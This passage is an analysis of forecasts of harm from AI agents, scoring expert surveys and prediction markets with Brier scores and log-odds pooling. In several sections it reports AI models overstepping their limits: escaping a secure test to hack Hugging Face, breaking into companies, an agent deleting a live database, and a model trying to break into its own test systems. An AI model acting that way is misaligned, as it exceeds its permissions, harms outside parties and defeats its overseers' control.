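*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, conducted in three rounds, with the experts seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10% chance of causing such harm.

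"Catastrophic" could mean more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. A single one of the 24 risks therefore got a higher probability than LEAP's experts imply by 2031 for an event with only 50 deaths or the same dollar loss. There are several reasons not to compare the two directly:

- MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale, also lists intangible catastrophes such as a "global loss of privacy" or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts had to use whichever kind of harm was most severe, so an expert could predict a catastrophe with no deaths and no invoice.
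- The main figures assume that nobody adds any new safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and misalignment, the risk closest to autonomous harm, fell from about 17% to 9%.
- Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. LEAP reports medians.
- Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Anyone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe.

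The scale also has a gap between the "severe" level, which stops at $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level, which starts at $100 billion. An expert who expected a $30 billion loss had to round up or down.

Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into one overall probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Many of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helps to make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

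The survey is better for ranking risks than for setting a probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also call the figures broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard 2% is consistent with 20%.

### How far to move towards a crowd

A forecaster who disagrees with a crowd should first convert the crowd's number into a forecast of the same event. For example, a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance that an agent will cause a $1 billion loss to outsiders in 2027, while Manifold's updated price is 27%. That price corresponds to about 0.31 expected incidents. If the forecaster thinks a quarter of those would involve undirected agents causing financial loss to outsiders, the expected number is 0.078, which gives a probability of about 7.5% to compare with the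 forecaster's 2.3%.

The next step is to average the two forecasts, preferably in log-odds, because the difference between 1% and 2% matters more than the difference between 50% and 51%. If $p$ is the forecaster's probability, $c$ is the converted crowd forecast and $w$ is the weight on the crowd, the new forecast $p'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1-w)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

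A weight of one quarter raises the forecast from 2.3% to 3.1%, and a weight of one half raises it to 4.2%. With the original 27%, unconverted, a weight of one half would give 8.5%.

How much weight to give each source is a matter of judgement. One half seems reasonable for a recent forecast by a large panel on nearly the same question, such as LEAP's on a 50-death event. A quarter suits the Manifold market in this example, since its price is more than a year old and the conversion is a guess. A market with fewer than ten traders should get a tenth at most. The MIT figures should get no weight as probabilities, though a forecaster who had ignored one of the highly ranked risks should reconsider it.

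The record of incidents can justify a smaller move. In May 2026, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance to a $100 million loss-of-control incident, which implies nearly 0.5 such incidents a year. If losses above $10 million are five times as common, as the middle assumption in the earlier threshold table implies, there should be more than two a year, with about a 90% chance of at least one in a given year. No such loss to outsiders has been documented. The market also counts losses to the agent's own operator, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to raise the 25% forecast for the $10 million question just because traders seem worried.

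## How past forecasts have fared

A crowd's track record also affects how much weight its forecasts deserve. By December 2026, at least eight yes/no questions about dangerous AI behaviour or AI-assisted attacks had resolved, all of them No. Events seem to have made a few other questions obsolete, but nobody is known to have closed them.

### The record so far

Most of the yes/no questions come from Metaculus. Two of its users, dschwarz and will_aldred, wrote the question on infrastructure disasters from the previous section and *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to*, which asked about thefts that people would blame on an AI cyberattack before 2025. Another Metaculus question, *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023), supplied the condition for one of the early questions about agents and harm. Manifold ran copies of several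 Metaculus questions, including *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country be*, and these copies show how the theft and voting questions resolved.

The table gives an early or average forecast where one is available, and otherwise the final one.

| Event | Forecast used | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM agent improves itself before July 2023 | Metaculus, average for May and June 2023 | About 12% | No | 0.015 |
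| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | Metaculus, average from May 2023 to December 2024 | About 3% | No | 0.001 |
| AI cyberattack steals $10 million of intellectual property before 2025 | Metaculus, September 2024 | 8% | No | 0.006 |
| AI gets the blame for a major attack on voting systems before 2025 | Metaculus, September 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Major cyberattack makes important use of LLMs before 2025 | Metaculus, final | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
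| AI independently gains unauthorised access before 2025 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| AI-enabled state attack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND, final | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| Toews's "first real AI safety incident" in 2025 | Manifold, April 2025 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| AI independently gains unauthorised access before 2033 | Metaculus, September 2024 | 91% | Apparently Yes, in 2026 | 0.008 if Yes |

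The eight resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.032, and the Toews market accounts for nine-tenths of the total error.

The last row is marked "apparently" Yes because Metaculus isn't known to have resolved the question. In Manifold's copy of the question, which stood at 88% in April 2025, "independently" means "without human guidance". Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face autonomously, so the hack seems to fit that wording.

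Two questions asked for a date.

| Event | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report of significant harm by an LLM agent | June 2023 | 5 May 2024 | 30 November 2023 to 13 January 2025 | Unresolved, with candidates from July 2025 |
| AI gains unauthorised access outside its designated environment | July 2025 | 10 July 2028 | 30 January 2027 to 15 May 2030 | January or July 2026 |
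| The same | November 2025 | 6 June 2029 | Not available | The same |

The 2023 question on harm was still unresolved in November 2025, and no later resolution is easy to find. It is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2027. According to Metaculus, forecasters gave only a 4.3% chance that it would resolve as no significant harm by an agent before the end of 2026. In the conditional version of the question, the chance of a late date was even lower, at 0.7%.

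### Why final probabilities flatter a crowd

A forecast for an event that hasn't happened should fall as the deadline approaches, because less time remains. Suppose the risk is constant and the probability is $p_0$ on the day a question opens. When a fraction $f$ of the period is left, the probability should be

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_0)^f$$

A forecaster who starts a one-year question at 20% and learns nothing new about the risk should be at about 11% after six months and 1.8% with one month to go. If the event never happens, the Brier score is 0.04 for the opening forecast and 0.0003 for the one made in the last month. The later score is more than 100 times better only because less time remained for the event to happen.

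In April 2025, Manifold traders put a 15% chance on an incident causing $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths by the end of that year. By October, they had lowered it to 8%. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the chance would have fallen to about 5% because less of the year remained, so traders either became slightly more worried or were slow to update.

Metaculus doesn't always display old forecasts, but its baseline score makes it possible to estimate them. For a yes/no question, the score at any moment is

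$$S = 100\,(1 + \log_2 q)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that eventually occurred. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, so $q = 2^{S/100 - 1}$ gives the constant forecast that would have earned the same average.

The infrastructure question ended at 0.5%, but Metaculus gives the crowd a baseline score of 95.1, which corresponds to a constant forecast of about 3.3%. The gap is larger for the question about self-improving agents. The final forecast was 1%, but the score of 81.3 corresponds to 12%, and so the Brier score in the table is about 150 times worse than the final forecast would have earned. (The true average may have been slightly lower, because any time before the first forecast also reduces the score.)

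No score of this kind is available for the LLM cyberattack question or RAND's, so their Brier scores in the table are probably too good. The RAND Forecasting Initiative defines its 4% as the last aggregate forecast before the question closed, more than six months after it opened.

The 5% forecast of unauthorised access before 2025 has the opposite problem. Metaculus opened that question for a single day, three weeks before the deadline. A 5% chance in three weeks implies about a 57% chance over a full year at the same rate. The 29 forecasters may not have meant to imply a risk that high. People often round small probabilities up, and some of the 5% may have allowed for the possibility that the question would be resolved leniently.

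### Correct answers on short deadlines

Excluding the Toews market, crowds gave low probabilities to seven events, and none of them happened. This is the best evidence that crowds have any skill at forecasting this subject. They could easily have overestimated the risk, since several of the questions opened within months of ChatGPT's and Auto-GPT's releases.

But anyone who answered 0% every time would have beaten the crowds with a perfect score, because none of those questions resolved Yes. If we also count the question about access before 2033, which did resolve Yes, the average Brier score over the nine questions is 0.11 for always answering 0% and 0.03 for the crowds (lower is better).

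We also can't judge from seven No answers whether the probabilities were accurate. If the questions were independent and each forecast in the table was exactly right, the chance of seven No answers was about 70%. If every event was three times as likely as the crowd thought, the chance was still 31%. Someone who considered those two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now give the first a probability of about 69%.

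The LLM cyberattack question deserves the most attention because it used the same $10 million threshold as the model question for 2027. According to the criteria reproduced by Manifold, it would resolve yes if an attack using LLMs killed someone, did at least $10 million of damage, or left a hospital, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million unable to perform its basic functions. The final crowd forecast, from 132 forecasters, was 0.4%.

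The forecasters were right that the question would resolve No, but nobody knows whether they were right about the use of LLMs in serious attacks. The June 2024 ransomware attack on London's blood-testing provider arguably met the condition about medical facilities. The question still resolved No, presumably because no credible source had reported that the attackers used an LLM, and criminals rarely publish their methods. One trader on the Manifold copy also asked whether phishing emails mass-produced by an LLM would count.

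### Dates that came too early and too late

In 2023, forecasters expected agents to cause significant harm sooner than they did. The earliest candidates in the public record are the deletion of a live database by Replit's AI agent in July 2025 and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, which was misuse but also counts under the forecast question. They came 14 and 18 months after the median forecast date, and both fell outside the middle half of the forecast.

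Forecasters in 2025 expected unauthorised access later than it happened. In July 2025, the 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated* (2025) gave less than a 25% chance of this happening before 30 January 2027. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July 2026, two years before their median. By November 2025, the median had moved 11 months later. With so few forecasters, one or two newcomers could have caused the shift.

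Companies have since disclosed earlier break-ins, which make this error larger. The one Anthropic disclosed dates from January 2026. Google's Gemini also broke into three companies in May, according to a report quoted by Willison. If the January break-in counts as the first case, the median forecast from July 2025 was two and a half years too late.

These misses look much worse than the scores for the yes/no questions. In effect, the 2023 crowd gave 75% to significant harm by 13 January 2025. If nothing had qualified by then, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.56. The 2025 crowd gave under 25% to unauthorised access by 11 July 2026, which scores at least 0.56. This comparison is a little unfair because each deadline is chosen after the answer is known. Even with well-calibrated forecasts, half of all events fall outside the middle half of the forecast, so two misses out of two would happen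 by chance a quarter of the time.

The errors in opposite directions may have a common cause. In 2023, forecasters had just watched people give Auto-GPT access to the internet, and they probably overestimated how competent it was. By 2025 agents were far more competent, but a forecaster could easily have overestimated what breaking into a company required. The incidents of 2026 often required neither exceptional skill nor an agent with a goal of its own. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

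The format of a question may also affect the forecast. If the risk is constant over time, the 5% forecast for three weeks of December 2024 implies a median date of October 2025, and the November 2025 forecast of 95% for "before 2033" implies a median in mid-2027. People who were asked directly for a date that November gave June 2029. The two November forecasts are compatible if the risk doubles about every two years, and the questions were worded differently, but the direct answer was still the furthest from the event. When the range of possible dates runs to the end of 2049, people may spread their probability over years they have hardly thought about.

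### Too few questions, and too much alike

The questions in the first table are not independent tests. The ones on theft, infrastructure and voting systems could resolve Yes only if somebody blamed an AI for a cyberattack before 2025. If investigators did not routinely look for AI involvement, all three would resolve No. Manifold's copies also add no independent evidence, because they resolve the same way as the originals.

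A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative as $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between outcomes. Nobody knows its value for these questions, but if it were 0.5, the seven No answers would provide less evidence than two independent ones. It would take 29 independent No answers in a row to be 95% confident that the events were happening less than 10% of the time.

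The record is also biased towards No, because a question resolves No at its deadline without any investigation, while a possible Yes can stay unresolved for years as people argue about it. The two Metaculus questions most likely to count against a sceptic, on significant harm and on access before 2033, have no known resolution.

Questions with probabilities near 50% would be the best test of calibration, but most of their outcomes are unclear too. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 40% chance that there would be a cybersecurity incident that year that could be "directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior", and a month later they gave 46%. Deleting important data in a live system counted as a cybersecurity incident, and Replit's agent did that in July. But this was the market that required proof of malice, so a No resolution would be weak evidence about how often agents delete databases.

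A similar problem affects Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), where three forecasters gave a 19% probability for 2025. The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations might qualify. The forecast's Brier score is 0.66 if the answer is Yes and 0.04 if it is No, so the score depends more on how the resolver interprets "large-scale" than on what the forecasters knew.

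Two Manifold markets close on 31 December. When last recorded in spring 2026, the probability was 25% for a $100 million loss of control and 21% for serious damage to a major company. If both resolve No, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.06 and 0.04.

### How accurate crowds are on AI questions

Larger studies partly make up for this shortage, though they cover other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a Brier score of 0.084 for the Metaculus community on 568 resolved yes/no questions of all kinds. Three AI models, including the older GPT-4o, did worse, scoring between 0.161 and 0.183. All three leaned towards Yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Newer models forecast much better, but it is worth checking whether they share this bias before using them for questions about disasters.

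Studies restricted to AI questions are older and show less accurate forecasts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* calculated a Brier score of 0.2027 for the community, and *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* found 0.210 in the AI categories. According to the second study, a forecaster could get the same score by always giving 54% to the outcome that occurred, which sounds barely better than guessing.

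In its own 2023 analysis, Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 and rejected the claim that its crowd was "near chance" on AI. It argued that the claim relied on a small subset of the questions, and that forecasters did better when predicting dates or quantities. The three studies probably share many questions, so their agreement isn't surprising.

The platform has the better of this argument, because a score of about 0.20 doesn't necessarily mean bad forecasts. If a forecaster who says $p$ is right about how often such events happen, the expected Brier score is

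$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 72% have an average Brier score of about 0.20, while those of 3% average about 0.03. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that the crowd's score was almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities were right. The forecasters were about as unsure as they should have been on average, but some individual probabilities could still have been much too high and others much too low.

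RAND's question was about something unlikely, so for the same reason, its 0.0016 isn't evidence that RAND's crowd was 50 times better than Metaculus's.

The number of forecasters is a poor guide to accuracy, at least on some AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analysed questions that asked for a quantity. About 70% of the final forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the range, but the average score was well below that of other Metaculus questions of this type. According to the copy published by Open Philanthropy, accuracy was unrelated to the number of forecasters or to the time between a question's closing and its resolution, which it describes as in mild tension with other research on crowds. Adding forecasters won't correct a mistake they all make, though a market with three traders still deserves less trust than one with 70.

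In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave human extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. The tournament also included shorter-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 of these that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so the track record doesn't help in choosing between their extinction forecasts.

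### The 2025 survey and the hacking benchmark

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the year's progress in AI, and 421 did. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that the median forecast was close on most tests of AI ability. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

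The exception was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best AI score was 35% at the time of the forecast. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, but the actual score was 82%, so even enthusiasts expected only a little over half of the improvement that occurred.

Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and suggested two reasons their forecasts were too low. Some people relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench looks dangerous, but companies published them anyway. The second mistake is relevant to forecasts of harm by agents, which also depend on what companies disclose. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models.

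Forecasters have long underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2021–2023 experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark progress, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI.

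Respondents to the 2025 survey also had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models.

| OpenAI's risk rating | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
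| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category | None |

The three questions that resolved Yes have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to conclude that the crowd forecasts badly, but its forecasts on them looked mediocre, which is a useful contrast with the seven questions that resolved No.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, 70% of the ranges contained the result. On the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% did, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the true figure. The average across all seven questions with ranges was 77%, close to the 80% target. Respondents weren't generally overconfident, but they did badly on hacking and revenue, which both matter for forecasting expensive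 damage by agents.

They also expected public concern to grow faster than it did. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that count on a public backlash to restrain agents.

### Was the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable?

Epoch AI argued from earlier test results that the attack was within the models' known abilities. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could already take over a realistic simulated company network, work that the UK AI Security Institute estimated would take human experts several days. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol had also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the attack used at least three such flaws, one after another.

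This is convincing for a forecast made in early July 2026, but less so for one made a year earlier. Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability shows both models far above the previous trend, so a careful extrapolation in 2025 would have put this level of skill later than it arrived.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge past forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* claims in its title that people knew, rather than just expected, what would happen. To count as a successful forecast, an expectation needs a date and a probability recorded beforehand, and the forecasts recorded on Metaculus pointed to 2028 or 2029.

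Epoch AI admits that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but there was some warning that a model might choose to attack. Its article mentions an earlier test in which the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model tried to break directly into the systems running the test and set off a security alert. A forecaster who knew about that case had reason to expect agents to leave their assigned targets when they got stuck.

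A first break-in didn't require the most advanced skills. The model in Anthropic's January incident was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before the big jump in Epoch AI's index. A forecaster who waited for models that could find unknown flaws would have been at least several months late on the simpler question of unauthorised access.

### What a forecaster should change

Forecasts of ability and forecasts of damage need different corrections. For break-ins and other acts that depend mainly on skill, a forecaster should extrapolate the latest test results, then allow months rather than years for an agent to do the same outside a test. For expensive damage, the only date forecast on record was too early, and it is much less certain that a break-in will lead to such damage. Agents broke into several companies in 2026 without causing a documented loss of $10 million. The break-in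 forecasts were too slow, but that is not a reason to move up the 2027 forecast for damage.

Anyone forecasting a date should also work out the probabilities it implies for a few fixed deadlines. Someone with a median of July 2028 could have asked whether they would bet at the implied odds of more than three to one against a break-in by the end of 2026. If they wouldn't, their forecast gave too little probability to early dates.

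A run of No answers is a poor reason to push a low forecast close to zero. Cutting a forecast from 4% to 0.4% improves the Brier score by only 0.0016 if the event doesn't happen, but worsens it by 0.07 if it does. The cut improves the expected score only if the true chance is below 2.2%, and a forecaster would need about 135 independent No answers in a row to be 95% confident that it is.

Forecasters should save each forecast with its date, and platforms should publish scores for forecasts at fixed points, such as the day after a question opens and its midpoint, alongside the final scores. For the model question, a forecast made on 1 January 2027 is a much better test of skill than one made the following December.

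Forecasting damage by agents also requires more questions that could go either way within a year or two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Questions about agents would use thresholds such as $100,000 in losses to outsiders that nobody directed the agent to cause, which might produce several Yes answers a year. About 60 independent questions would usually be enough to show that events forecast at 30% were happening 45% of the time.
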